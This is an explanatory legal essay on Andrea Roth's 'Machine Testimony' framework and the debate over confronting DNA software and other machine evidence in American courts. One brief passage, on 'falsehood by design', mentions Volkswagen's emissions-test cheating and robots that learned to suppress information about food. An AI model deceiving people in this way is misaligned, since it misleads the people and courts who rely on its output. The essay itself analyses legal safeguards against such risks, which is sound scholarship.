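# Reception and criticism of Andrea Roth's "Machine Testimony" framework

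## What did Roth claim about machines as sources of testimony?

"Machine testimony" is a label in American evidence law for information that a machine produces and a party offers in court as true, such as a breath-alcohol reading or a computed DNA match. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea in her 2017 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Machine Testimony*. She argued that the value of some machine output, like that of a human witness's testimony, depends on whether its source is credible, and that courts lack good ways to test that credibility. She also argued, more tentatively, that a machine can be a "witness" under the United States Constitution.

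Roth's opening example is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*. In January 2003 Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado at night near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegal re-entry. He said he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device, and at trial the government produced a Google Earth satellite image with a digital "tack", labelled with those coordinates, north of the border. The defence objected that this was hearsay, a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Kozinski (2015), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the tack made a clear assertion and would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed and labelled it by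 hand. But the court rejected the objection because the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, and here the program had worked out where the tack belonged.

Nobody at the trial had explained how the tack got onto the image. The appeal judges settled the point by typing the coordinates into Google Earth and getting an identical tack. Roth writes that the agent entered the coordinates for the trial image, though nothing in the trial record establishes this. Kozinski conceded that machines malfunction and that people tamper with them, but he treated those as authentication issues, and the defendant had raised no authentication objection. Roth reads the ruling as treating the tack like physical evidence, the product of a mechanical process. Kozinski's wording is closer to her own position than that reading suggests, because he wrote that the program itself made the relevant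 assertion. He concluded from this only that the hearsay rule did not apply.

### The legal background

The hearsay rule pushes people to give their accounts in court, under oath, face to face with the other side and open to cross-examination. Lawyers call the person who made an out-of-court statement the declarant, and the federal rules recognise only persons as declarants. Even where an exception lets the statement in, the opponent may still impeach the declarant. As Roth (2017) explained to newspaper readers in *Machine testimony and the law of evidence*, that means attacking the declarant's credibility, for instance by showing bias or inconsistency.

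The standard for authentication is low. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party must show that an item is what the party says it is, such as that a knife is the one from the scene or that a printout came from a particular device.

Expert opinion faces a stricter test. Under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert* (1993), it must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied, and judges consider factors such as testing, error rates and peer review. A minority of states keep the older *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientists generally accept the method. Roth points out in a later book chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, that both tests apply only to human experts. A prosecutor who offers machine output without an expert only has to meet the general requirements of relevance and authentication.

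The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause protects only criminal defendants, giving them the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court has limited that right to "testimonial" statements, roughly those made to serve as evidence. An affidavit usually qualifies, but a casual remark to an acquaintance does not. If the person who made a testimonial statement does not testify at trial, the prosecution can generally use the statement only if that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

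### From objects to sources

Roth starts from the difference between an object and a report. Suppose police find a large bloodstained knife in a defendant's purse. Once jurors know that the knife in court is the same one, they can look at it and judge for themselves what it proves. With a report, jurors may observe and reason perfectly well and still go wrong because the source was lying or mistaken.

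Evidence scholars sort the ways a human report can mislead into four "hearsay dangers": insincerity, ambiguity, faulty memory and misperception. Some courts have supposed that none of these apply to machines. Roth agrees that machine output is not hearsay but rejects that reason for it. A machine has no dishonest character and does not forget, but people design it, feed it information and operate it, and its parts wear out. She calls output that communicates information a "machine conveyance" and avoids "assertion" because that word implies intent in hearsay law. She calls the three ways such a source can mislead "black box dangers". Her most pressing examples come from DNA analysis, particularly probabilistic genotyping, software that computes how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a given person.

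Falsehood by design covers machines built to mislead and machines that learn to deceive in order to reach a goal. Roth's example of the first is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed diesel vehicles to report misleading figures during emissions tests. She names no DNA program that did this, though one written to inflate its match statistics would be equivalent. For learned deception, she cites an experiment in which robots came to suppress information about the location of food. Of the three dangers, falsehood by design had the fewest courtroom examples. In *Highlighting the Failure of Criminal Courts to Adequately Test Machine Evidence*, a review of the legal literature, Laguardia (2020) noted that no machine then in use in criminal proceedings had learned to lie.

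Inarticulateness arises when a machine's output is easily misread, even if its calculation is sound. Genotyping software, for example, relies on sample-based estimates of how common each genetic marker is in a population. If the program reports a match statistic without the likely sampling error, jurors cannot tell how uncertain the statistic is.

Analytical error is the machine's counterpart to human misperception. In Queensland, Australia, a "minor miscode" in a genotyping program altered the reported match statistics in several criminal cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. Even without a bug, programmers' contested choices can distort a result, such as where to set the threshold between a true genetic marker and background noise, and which population to use for comparison. *Trial by Machine* (Roth, 2016) had already discussed such hidden subjectivity in automated proof,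 and the following year's article treated it as a credibility problem.

One murder prosecution shows that the problem had practical consequences. After a twelve-year-old boy was strangled in Potsdam, New York, in 2011, police suspected Nick Hillary, a former boyfriend of the boy's mother. Analysts could not say whether he had contributed to a DNA mixture from under the boy's fingernail. The police sent the data to the creator of a program called TrueAllele, who reported no statistical support for a match. A new district attorney then had the same data run through a rival program, STRmix. By Roth's account, that analysis made Hillary 300,000 times more likely than a random person to be a contributor. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state laboratory had not completed its own validation studies, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016. If the prosecution had commissioned only the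 STRmix analysis, the defence might never have learned that another program gave a different result.

### Which outputs depend on credibility

Some uses of machines in proof do not raise these dangers. Roth sets aside machines that only convey human words. If an email reads "John ran the red light", the claim belongs to whoever wrote it. She also sets aside tools, such as the magnifying glass that helps a handwriting examiner or the device that copies DNA for later testing. Credibility does not matter when a party offers output for some purpose other than its truth, such as a printout offered only to show that the printer had ink.

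Roth calls everything else that conveys information credibility-dependent. This category ranges from photographs, film, and readings from basic instruments such as clocks and thermometers, through computer-generated business records and the devices and software that companies build for litigation, to expert systems and robots. Whether a machine's output belongs in it depends on what the output is offered to prove, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A printout from even the most opaque program raises no question of belief if it is used only to show that the ink cartridge worked. A mercury thermometer's reading does raise that question if it is offered as the temperature of a room, because the thermometer may have been hanging in front of an air duct.

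The boundary is not always clear. An automatic transcription service looks like a conduit, but it interprets speech and can make serious errors with a heavy accent, so it may need testing where a tape recorder would not. Roth treats a doctored email or photograph as a problem of authentication, not a new issue of machine credibility.

Roth's category of machine sources includes even thermometers, so it would be unworkable if membership always brought heavy obligations. Roth says it need not, because for some devices the risk of error is so low, or further information so burdensome to obtain, that ordinary treatment is enough.

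### Safeguards in place of a ban

Roth explicitly rejects a general rule excluding machine testimony in the way the hearsay rule excludes human statements. The hearsay rule works by forcing people to testify in court, and, as she put it in a 2025 interview with the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, nobody will see beads of sweat on a machine. A ban would also exclude evidence that is often better than the human testimony it replaces. A rule based on complexity or secrecy would exclude the wrong evidence, since Google Earth is complex and opaque but can still be relatively accurate. Roth is also critical of the hearsay rule itself, because it keeps out a great deal of relevant evidence and its many exceptions rest largely on tradition.

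Roth proposes giving jurors more information for assessing machine testimony, starting with safeguards that apply before any case exists. She argues that software meant for litigation should pass the testing that the software industry already prescribes. An expert who examined the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing device in New Jersey, documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The reviewing court did not exclude the results, but the state's supreme court ordered changes to the program.

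Roth argues that before trial, the opposing party should get access to the machine and time to run it with different assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. Disclosure might also include earlier runs on the same sample and, where necessary, the source code. The program TrueAllele has 170,000 lines of code, and Roth doubts that reading code is always the best approach. Freedom to experiment with the program may be just as useful.

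She would also extend the expert reliability test to the machine itself, but she warns that this will not be enough. Validation studies can show that a program rarely links the wrong person to a sample. They are much weaker at showing whether a match statistic is the right size, because no true value exists to compare it with. Both programs in the Hillary case had passed *Daubert* and *Frye* hearings in many jurisdictions.

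Roth argued that the testing of machine evidence should continue at trial. An opponent could impeach a machine with its own inconsistent outputs or with evidence of a programmer's bias. Judges could instruct jurors about particular weaknesses, and the law could require corroboration, as some jurisdictions do for the testimony of accomplices. One version would require a second opinion from another program, which Roth believed would have ended the Hillary prosecution before trial. She was more guarded about this by the time of her Berkeley Technology Law Journal interview, noting that a second program may not exist or may share the first's faulty assumptions. By then she had also proposed that developers be required to license their software to independent researchers as a condition of its use in court. She said TrueAllele's makers had refused such a request from Berkeley without considering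 it.

Roth's 2017 list set out possible rules, but she declined to insist on any particular one, which leaves lawmakers to decide which machines justify which expense.

### Two objections she anticipated

Some litigants argue that a machine only relays its programmer's words, so the programmer is the real declarant. This argument could help defendants, because it would keep the output from the jury unless the programmer came to court. Roth replies that designing a machine to report events is different from witnessing them. She cites a Fourth Circuit case about a blood test in which the technicians could not have said, independently of the machine's data, whether the blood contained drugs. With machine learning, the programmer is even less like a witness, because programmers often cannot predict what their programs will do.

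Roth borrows the idea of "distributed cognition", in which a conclusion can draw on many minds and instruments and still belong to the source that delivers it. A psychologist's diagnosis reflects her teachers, her textbooks and the relatives she interviewed, but courts do not treat her doctoral adviser as the true speaker. By the same reasoning, a programmer may be partly responsible for a machine's output without being its declarant.

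Roth concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because a human expert can judge how far to trust her sources, while most machines cannot second-guess their instructions. Jurors may therefore need the programmer's evidence more than they would need the adviser's. She argues that hearing from the programmer should be one way of testing the machine and should not be treated as a complete test. In the Berkeley Technology Law Journal interview, she added that a programmer on the stand may not know the program's earlier outputs or how it would respond to a different hypothetical.

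The other objection is that machines do not think, so it makes no sense to talk about believing them. Roth questions the premise, citing Alan Turing's proposal to call a machine "thinking" if it could pass for a person in written conversation. But her case does not depend on that reply, because she treats credibility as a legal construct whose purpose is accurate verdicts, and a source can mislead a jury whether or not it has a mind. This second answer is much stronger, but if the category is justified by improving accuracy, its value depends on courts failing to catch the same errors under existing rules.

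### The evidence claim and the constitutional claim

The proposals described so far concern the law of evidence, so legislatures and rule-making committees could adopt them piecemeal, for both civil and criminal trials, without a new reading of the Constitution. Roth also argues that accusatory machine output, especially from proprietary software created for litigation, may sometimes trigger the Sixth Amendment right of confrontation. In her view, that right should mean "meaningful impeachment", a chance to probe a source's credibility by any effective means, not only cross-examination.

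Laguardia saw the constitutional question as the crux of the article, but Roth gave it only about twelve of eighty-odd pages and wrote that it deserved "Article-length treatment". The constitutional claim is also harder to win than the case for safeguards, because a constitutional right would bind every state whatever its evidence rules, and the claim has to overcome a doctrine that courts have built around statements by people. In Lizarraga-Tirado's case, Kozinski rejected it in one sentence, reasoning that the tack was not hearsay and so admitting it did not violate the Confrontation Clause. A judge could accept every safeguard on Roth's list and still agree with him.

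## Can a machine be a "witness" whom a defendant may confront?

Roth's constitutional argument begins with an abuse that the framers of the Sixth Amendment wanted to end. In England, justices of the peace questioned witnesses in private, often in the justices' own parlours, and took down sworn statements. The Crown came to use these affidavits at trial in place of the witnesses. Roth writes that even if everyone acted in good faith, an affidavit could contain mistakes, omissions and a slant toward one version of events that the defendant could not probe. The oath and formal wording could also impress jurors more than they should.

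She sees the same features in software that the state builds or commissions to accuse people. The program produces an impressive result out of court, and the prosecution no longer needs a human expert to explain how it was reached. Officials still influence the result because they choose the data and the program. In the Hillary case, after one program had not included the suspect, the district attorney found another that would. The comparison also helps Roth answer the claim that the programmer is the real accuser. A justice of the peace shaped an affidavit through his questions, but the case still depended on whether the witness was credible.

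Roth is concerned with dignity as well as accuracy. A person who accuses another of a crime should have to stand behind the accusation. The people who build a machine can take moral responsibility, though the machine itself cannot, and Roth suggests that accusing someone may be easier through an algorithm.

The main obstacle is the wording of *Crawford*, which describes testimony as a "solemn declaration" made to establish a fact and refers to testimonial hearsay, which only people can produce. Roth concedes that a machine does not know it is accusing anyone, but she argues that the point of singling out solemn statements is to stop the state from replacing live witnesses with formal, untested accusations. The state can do that with software whether or not the software understands its role. This is a plausible account of the Clause's purpose, but to accept it, judges would have to look past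 the words of the test they have to apply.

### What would confronting a machine involve?

Roth bases her broader reading of "confronted" on two lines of cases. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a child to testify by closed-circuit television, outside the defendant's presence. It said the Confrontation Clause's central concern was to secure reliability through rigorous adversarial testing. In *Jencks v. United States* (1957) and the earlier *Gordon* case, the Court made prosecutors hand over their witnesses' previous statements so the defence could decide whether they were useful for impeachment. Roth infers a general right of meaningful impeachment from these cases.

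A defendant's means of testing a machine's credibility could include the disclosures Roth also proposes as evidence rules, written questions about the program's settings answered by people who know it, and having a defence expert watch the test. A programmer might also testify before a scientific commission, and return whenever the software changed, instead of appearing at every trial. Roth does not want a fixed list. A judge would ask whether the defendant had been unable to test a key aspect of a critical machine's credibility, much as courts already do when a trial judge cuts off questions about a witness's bias.

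The precedents give this reading limited support. *Jencks* and *Gordon* did not invoke the Sixth Amendment, and *Crawford* later overruled a line of cases that had made reliability the test. Roth admits in a footnote that *Crawford* arguably rejected *Craig*'s focus on results. In *The Fallacy of "Live" Confrontation*, Roth (2023) notes that the Court has also declined to find a confrontation right to a witness's earlier statements, or a right to impeach an absent declarant with outside evidence of a previous false allegation. A court could therefore accept that a machine is a witness and still deny the defendant most of what Roth thinks is needed to confront it.

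### How courts have ruled

The leading decision against Roth is *United States v. Washington* (2007), a Fourth Circuit blood-test case that she uses to show that technicians are not the source of a machine's data. Technicians had run a driver's blood through a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates and measures chemicals, and their laboratory's director testified about the results in their place. The majority reasoned that the raw data came from the machine and that only a person can make a "statement", so the data were not hearsay and the Confrontation Clause did not apply. It treated doubts about reliability as a matter for authentication. Roth agrees that the data came from the machine but rejects the conclusion that the Clause did not apply.

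Other federal courts soon agreed. In *Moon* (2008), the Seventh Circuit asked how anyone could cross-examine a gas chromatograph, and in *Lamons* (2008), the Eleventh Circuit said that the Confrontation Clause concerns human witnesses. In 2017, Roth listed similar rulings on breath tests, DNA typing and red-light cameras.

*People v. Lopez* (2012) shows what this approach can leave out. An analyst, Jorge Peña, tested a driver's blood for alcohol, but a colleague testified at trial. Most of the laboratory report was output from a gas chromatograph. The California Supreme Court held that these pages raised no confrontation issue, since a machine cannot be cross-examined, and that Peña's signature and initials on them were not a statement by him. The report also included details linking the sample to the defendant, such as her name and a booking number. The court held that these details were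 not testimonial either, because nobody had signed, certified or sworn to them.

Justice Goodwin Liu, dissenting, replied that the colleague's analysis had no value without the link between the defendant's blood and the results. *Rise of the Machines* (Sites 2014) calls this the problem of source. An instrument can measure the alcohol in a vial, but a person usually has to say whose blood it was. Sites argues that this assertion will often be testimonial even if the measurement is not.

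Liu also worried that courts might "gradually recreate through machines instead of magistrates" the private evidence-gathering that the Clause was meant to prevent. Roth quotes this passage in support of her argument. Liu shared her concern but did not endorse her answer. Her quotation starts just after he wrote that he expressed "no ultimate view" on whether machine results can fall under the Clause.

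The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In *Melendez-Diaz* (2009), it held that analysts' sworn certificates identifying a drug were testimonial. In *Bullcoming* (2011), it held that prosecutors could not replace the analyst who had certified a blood-alcohol report with a colleague who had taken no part in the test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in her concurrence that the Court was not deciding whether a state could introduce raw machine data together with an expert's testimony. Coleman points out in *Human Confrontation* (2026) that even this hypothetical includes a human witness. Roth's 2017 article treated the question as open. Her 2023 essay cites Sotomayor as positing that raw data need not be confronted, which goes further than the concurrence did.

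*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) closed off one way around these rulings. A substitute expert had based his opinions on an absent analyst's notes and report, which Arizona's courts had treated as background to his testimony. The Supreme Court held that when an absent analyst's statements support an expert's opinion only if true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. The Court did not decide whether the records were testimonial. Because a person had written them, an expert who interprets only machine output can still rely on the reasoning in *Washington*. *Smith* may give prosecutors more reason to prefer such output, since human notes are now more likely to be excluded.

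A few judges have been less willing to separate a machine's output from the people who help produce it. In *Young v. United States* (2013), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals thought it "too simplistic" to call DNA profiles merely machine data, because they can depend on human judgment. In *Commonwealth v. Weeden* (2023), a Pennsylvania case about a report from the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, Justice David Wecht wrote separately that admitting such a report as substantive evidence undermined the interests behind the Confrontation Clause.

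### *Wakefield*: a program and its creator

*People v. Wakefield* closely tests Roth's argument because it involved TrueAllele, the kind of proprietary software she had in mind as an accuser. A New York jury convicted John Wakefield of murder after hearing the program's DNA results. TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, testified, but the defence never got the source code. Wakefield argued that the code itself was the declarant, so he could not confront his accuser without it.

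The intermediate appeals court rejected this argument in 2019. It agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, but held that the declarant was Perlin, whom the defence had been able to cross-examine. The court accepted that the results came from distributed cognition between people and technology, and did not rule out that an artificial intelligence system could someday be a declarant. Roth uses distributed cognition to show that a machine can be a source in its own right, but the court still traced the report to a human.

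New York's highest court affirmed in 2022 and, according to *Algorithmic Accountability and the Sixth Amendment* (2023), adopted the lower court's reasoning. Judge Jenny Rivera, concurring, concluded that Wakefield did have a Sixth Amendment right to review the source code and criticised the trial court for protecting it as a trade secret. Her opinion comes close to the remedy Roth wants, but she considered the error harmless because of the other evidence against him. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2022.

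Roth cites *Wakefield* as holding that TrueAllele's output did not implicate the Confrontation Clause. The 2019 court reasoned more narrowly, treating the report as testimonial and finding that Perlin's appearance was enough to satisfy the Clause. The difference may not matter much to a defendant who wants to know how the program works.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court reached a more useful result for the defence on different grounds. It ordered the disclosure of TrueAllele's source code and development records, under a protective order, so that defence experts could examine them before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use. The court based this access on the *Frye* test for scientific evidence and the defendant's particular need for the material, so it did not have to decide that a program can be a witness. *Pickett* is therefore good support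 for Roth's proposals on testing machines, but not for her reading of the Constitution.

### Does someone have to take the stand?

Most scholars who considered the question before Roth thought that only the people behind a machine could be witnesses. She names Erick Poorbaugh and a writer called Neville as examples. Their view fits the text of the Confrontation Clause more easily than hers and gives the defendant someone to question. But it does not answer Roth's objection that a programmer may be unable to explain a particular result.

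Sites also started from the people involved, arguing that under the best reading of existing law, whether an operator must face cross-examination depends on how much control they have over the machine. An operator who makes real choices should be cross-examined, and might admit to fabricating data or realise on the stand that a procedure had gone wrong. But as machines do more of the work, fewer operators will qualify, and Sites expected this part of the confrontation right to approach "extinction".

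Sites suggested that the Clause "might evolve" to prevent this. Courts could exclude machine output unless the prosecution showed that the machine was accurate, the laboratory had followed its protocols and the data came from the defendant's sample. This anticipates Roth's view that confrontation can take forms other than cross-examination, though Sites would make the prosecution prove reliability, whereas Roth concentrates on giving the defence the means to attack it. Sites also asked what such a right would add to existing evidence rules. Roth answers that *Daubert* and *Frye* are not constitutional requirements, so a state could abandon them and admit relevant, authenticated machine output without testing its credibility.

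Welton (2024), a student author who credits Roth with "paving the way", tries to show that Roth's idea would work in practice. *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* classifies machines by the features that affect reliability and dignity, and uses those features to decide which forms of confrontation would be most meaningful for each. The options include source-code disclosure, wider discovery, letting the defendant experiment with the machine, and live testimony. This is a good answer to judges who say that nobody can confront a machine. It is a weaker answer to the courts' other objection, that a machine is not a "witness", because a procedure can be practical without the Constitution requiring it.

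According to Coleman, Sherman Clark thinks it would be a "mistake" to define what algorithms do as testimony. In *Confronting Algorithms*, Clark (2024) worries that people who use AI for ethically serious tasks may avoid facing their responsibility for what they delegate. He argues that bearing this responsibility helps people develop empathy, honesty and dignity, and he calls practices that make them bear it "conscience catchers". On this view, treating software as the accuser is dangerous because the people who chose to use it can stop thinking of themselves as accusers.

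Roth shares much of this concern. Her 2017 article cites Clark's earlier work for the idea that accusers should stand behind their accusations, and one reason she gives for applying the Clause to software is that software lets people evade that duty. She can also reply that calling a machine a source does not excuse its makers, just as the witness's role did not make the justice of the peace irrelevant. This reply answers Clark's objection to the label better than it answers his concern about responsibility. A defendant who received the source code and every earlier output would have much more material for challenging the evidence, but nobody would necessarily have to appear in court and stand behind the accusation.

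Coleman bases his own proposal on that gap. He agrees with Roth that some machine statements are testimonial. He argues that if an analyst's laboratory report triggers the confrontation right, an automated report that serves the same purpose should too, because otherwise police could avoid confrontation by replacing analysts with machines. He also argues that the hearsay rules' definition of a statement cannot limit a constitutional right. But he holds that only cross-examining a live human can satisfy the Clause, and that machine output should be inadmissible if the prosecution cannot produce a suitable person.

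Some of Coleman's reasons for requiring a human are practical. People can take an oath, show discomfort and recant, and most defendants will understand a person's explanation better than code. But he would require a human even if machines became perfectly reliable, because he thinks dignity requires an accuser to face the defendant and acknowledge him as a person. He relies on Sir Walter Raleigh's 1603 treason trial, a central example in *Crawford*. The prosecution read out the accusations of Raleigh's alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham, and the judges refused Raleigh's demand that Cobham come and accuse him "face to face". Coleman also notes that the Clause says "confronted", not "contested".

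Coleman proposes a "proximate witness", the closest suitable person to the machine's statement. Courts would consider the person's knowledge of the technology, involvement in the process, ability to speak for all its stages and responsibility for the result. In a fully automated DNA laboratory, for example, an analyst with real authority to overturn the program's report might review it, adopt it and then testify. Coleman accepts that such a witness could not answer every question, but he argues that the Supreme Court requires an opportunity for effective, not perfect, cross-examination, and that the defence may benefit when a witness has to admit ignorance in front of the jury.

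Roth had answered much of this before Coleman published. *What Machines Can Teach Us about "Confrontation"* (Roth, 2022) argues that the law's focus on cross-examination owes more to historical accident than to principle. She points to the growing role of lawyers after the founding and to John Henry Wigmore's influential evidence treatise of 1903. She would read the Clause as a right to scrutinise the government's proof "whatever its form". That right would include out-of-court discovery of important information about the proof, whether or not the information helps the defence. This is broader than her 2017 position, which presumed that the Clause did not cover physical evidence. Under the broader reading, it matters less whether a machine is a "witness", but the reading is also further from the Clause's text, which uses that word.

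In her 2023 essay, Roth applies the point to live testimony, comparing courts' attachment to it with the belief that a concert is the pure form of music and a recording a poor copy. She argues that concerts and recordings each have their own strengths, and that courts should likewise judge a procedure by how well it helps the defence find a weakness and show it to the jury. For DNA software, she thinks a defendant would be "much better off" with access before trial than with a chance to question the machine or its programmer in court. Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn had similarly called cross-examining a DNA technician a weak test.

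Roth's argument about accuracy is persuasive. A proximate witness could sincerely adopt a mistaken result, and cross-examination might never reveal that the program gave a different answer under slightly different assumptions. Her reply about dignity is weaker, because Coleman's claim does not depend on whether live testimony exposes errors. Roth also accepts that physical confrontation is a critical part of criminal trials, and she wrote in 2017 that something may be lost if nobody responsible for a machine's accusation has to vouch for it in court.

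The two approaches could lead to different results in *Wakefield*. Perlin created the program and testified about it, so he would probably count as a proximate witness, and Coleman's basic requirement would be met even though the code stayed secret. Under Roth's approach, that secrecy could violate the confrontation right. Coleman discusses a "human-plus" option that would give defendants both a person to confront and access to the machine, but he treats it as a possible addition to the right rather than its minimum.

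## Do existing evidence rules already handle machine output?

A criminal defendant who fails to persuade a court that a program is a "witness" can still rely on the ordinary rules of evidence, which are all that a party to a civil case has. Roth argues that under these rules, machine output can reach a jury before anyone has tested whether it should be believed. The simplest reply is that judges already test this through the authentication requirement.

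### Is authentication enough?

Rule 901(b)(9), one of the listed ways of authenticating an item, seems designed for machine output. It covers evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". If prosecutors always had to show that a DNA program was accurate before jurors saw its output, Roth's complaint would be much weaker.

One problem is that Rule 901, which governs authentication, sets a lower standard of proof than Rule 702. Under Rule 901, the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that the item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that an expert's method is reliable. Weak evidence that a machine is accurate could therefore satisfy Rule 901 but not Rule 702.

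Roth's more basic objection is that authentication establishes an item's relevance, not its reliability. Proof that a printout came from TrueAllele, and from the right sample, connects it to the case but does not show that the match statistic is right. She denies that Rule 901(b)(9) is an accuracy requirement and describes it as a one-off provision, created in 1968 for computerised business records. Her reading sounds odd given the rule's wording, but Rule 901(b) only gives examples of how to authenticate evidence, so a party who cannot show accuracy may choose another route, such as calling a witness who knows what the printout is.

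In her Cambridge University Press chapter on digital and machine evidence, Roth uses Google Earth to show what authentication leaves out. Researchers have studied how accurate the program is for reconstructing road accidents, and she would require a study of that kind before courts admit algorithmic proof. She also cites *Lopez*, the California blood-alcohol case, as an example of a court admitting machine results without an expert, but it is a poor example because a colleague of the absent analyst testified about the results.

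Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, agrees that authentication is the wrong test, and in a 2025 article he called for the repeal of Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that the provision is "an apple among oranges" because it concerns a system that produces documents, recordings or images, while every other entry in Rule 901(b)'s list helps to authenticate a particular item. Whether a system works is a question of validity, and he thinks the undemanding standard for authentication should not govern it.

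The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, partly agreed. Its reporter, Daniel Capra, wrote in October 2025 that the provision was "problematic" because it confuses authenticity with reliability. But he warned that repeal could make it harder to authenticate readings from simple devices, such as electric scales and blood pressure machines. That November, the committee called the provision an "odd fit" but left it unchanged.

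*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, checks that warning against recent cases. A search of two legal databases for federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 found only nineteen that discussed authentication under the provision. The court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in twelve. The party offering the evidence had used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases. More often the judge or the opponent raised it, and opponents sometimes did so to complain that the other side should have used it. No case involved scales or blood pressure machines. Nearly all the evidence came from phones, computers, GPS units and similar electronics, and only one case involved AI, which had allegedly decrypted and organised a set of messages.

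Nineteen written opinions cannot show how often lawyers rely on the provision. Judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody contests, so a scale reading admitted without argument would usually not appear in one, as the essay acknowledges. Twelve out of nineteen is therefore not an admission rate for machine evidence generally. The sample also cannot measure Roth's gap, because output that reached a jury unchallenged would mostly be missing from it. The opinions are better evidence of how judges reason when the issue comes up.

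Some of those judges treated accuracy as a requirement. A Louisiana court considering Google Earth screenshots of a roof relied on the Ninth Circuit's remark in *Lizarraga-Tirado* that a party would have to establish the program's "reliability and accuracy". A New York court refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages across the board because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origins or reliability. A Mississippi court faulted certificates for a delivery truck's tracking data because they did not address the system's accuracy. Roth's statement that Rule 901(b)(9) is not an accuracy requirement is therefore too strong as a description of practice. But the study also partly supports her. In seventeen of the opinions, the party offering the evidence had not relied on the rule, and in ten of those the evidence was still admissible or potentially so. Thirteen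 of the nineteen opinions mentioned the easier route of authenticating evidence through a witness with knowledge.

The essay concludes that Rule 901(b)(9) is misplaced but should probably stay for now. In one Eighth Circuit case, a witness described using an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, though she did not know how the device worked internally. Proposed Rule 707, the draft federal rule on machine output offered without an expert, now covers only AI, so it would not apply to evidence like hers. Without Rule 901(b)(9), such evidence might face no reliability test.

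Capra answers that the federal rules have never tested all evidence for reliability, only categories that carry special risks, such as expert opinion. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every untested machine reading reveals a gap in the rules, and it leaves Roth to show that machine output is one of the risky categories. The black box dangers she describes are a strong reason to count DNA software as risky, but a much weaker reason to count an AirTag.

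### Witnesses or processes?

In *Beyond the Witness* (2019), Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn accept that the rules have a gap but think lawyers describe it badly when they start from witnesses. They compare two defective chairs. If an artisan made the chair, a court would want to question him about his materials and choices. If the chair came off a production line, the design and quality controls matter, and the testimony of any one line worker is irrelevant. They argue that evidence law still treats most evidence as if an artisan had made it.

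Cheng and Nunn's "Beyond the Witness" sorts evidence by where its reliability comes from, so a machine's involvement does not determine the category. A shop receipt is "process-based" even though a clerk scanned the goods, because any other clerk would have produced the same one. A series of photographs showing a building decay is partly "person-based", because the jury has to take the photographer's word for the dates. The process-based category is wider than Roth's in one respect, because it includes routine human work.

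For process-based evidence, Cheng and Nunn would replace the witness's appearance with "enhanced discovery". The opponent would get calibration results, performance reviews and operating procedures, and in some cases access to the machine itself. A defendant might run known samples through an instrument, or test a laboratory by sending it disguised samples. A new counterpart to the hearsay rule would admit the evidence once the opponent had been able to examine the process, with exceptions such as those for government-certified machines or ordinary cameras and phones. Business records would lose what Cheng and Nunn call their "free pass", because a company's procedures can give employees reasons to inflate the numbers.

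Much of this overlaps with Roth's proposals, and Cheng and Nunn cite her as an ally. In her published response, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth praises their work but rejects the division between persons and processes because, she argues, most evidence mixes the two. Cheng and Nunn classify the DNA profile prepared by an outside laboratory in *Williams v. Illinois* (2012) as process-based. Roth points out that such a profile also depends on rules people wrote for telling genetic markers from noise, and on analysts' decisions to override those rules. In *Roberts v. United States*, such a decision determined whether the defendant counted as the source of the DNA.

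The drug certificate in *Melendez-Diaz* shows why the classification matters. An analyst had sworn that a substance was cocaine, and the prosecution offered the certificate without calling the analyst. Cheng and Nunn argue that bringing analysts to court for this purpose achieves little. An analyst who processes countless samples will not remember this one, and testifying takes time away from the laboratory. In their view, the result's reliability depends on the instrument and the laboratory's controls, so the defendant would learn more by examining those.

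Roth replies that the certificate contained more than a machine result. It also gave a chemist's personal assurance, under oath, that the machine had been properly calibrated, cleaned and maintained. That assurance must have been largely implicit, because the certificate stated only that the substance was cocaine. But somebody had to look after the machine, and could have done it badly or lied about it. If a court labels the whole certificate process-based, the human part is not scrutinized.

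Roth agrees that the chemist would remember nothing useful, and she does not claim that cross-examination would have exposed a mistake. She cites David Sklansky's observation that none of the wrongful convictions based on misleading forensic evidence involved hearsay. She suggests requiring laboratories to keep and disclose their maintenance and contamination logs. She still thinks Cheng and Nunn go too far in treating courtroom safeguards as a waste of time whenever evidence has a large standardised element, and she notes that questions about an expert's bias can matter. Because she concedes that questioning the chemist would probably have been fruitless, the drug certificate supports that point much less well than it supports the argument against letting one label decide everything.

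Roth's response also leaves out part of her opponents' position. She reports that they think *Melendez-Diaz* was wrong, and they do criticise it at length. But later in the same article they classify the certificate as witness-based because the analyst knew which result was wanted, and they accept that using it without live testimony violated the Confrontation Clause. This passage would have helped her. If the inventors of the distinction can put one certificate on both sides of it, trial judges are likely to have trouble applying it too.

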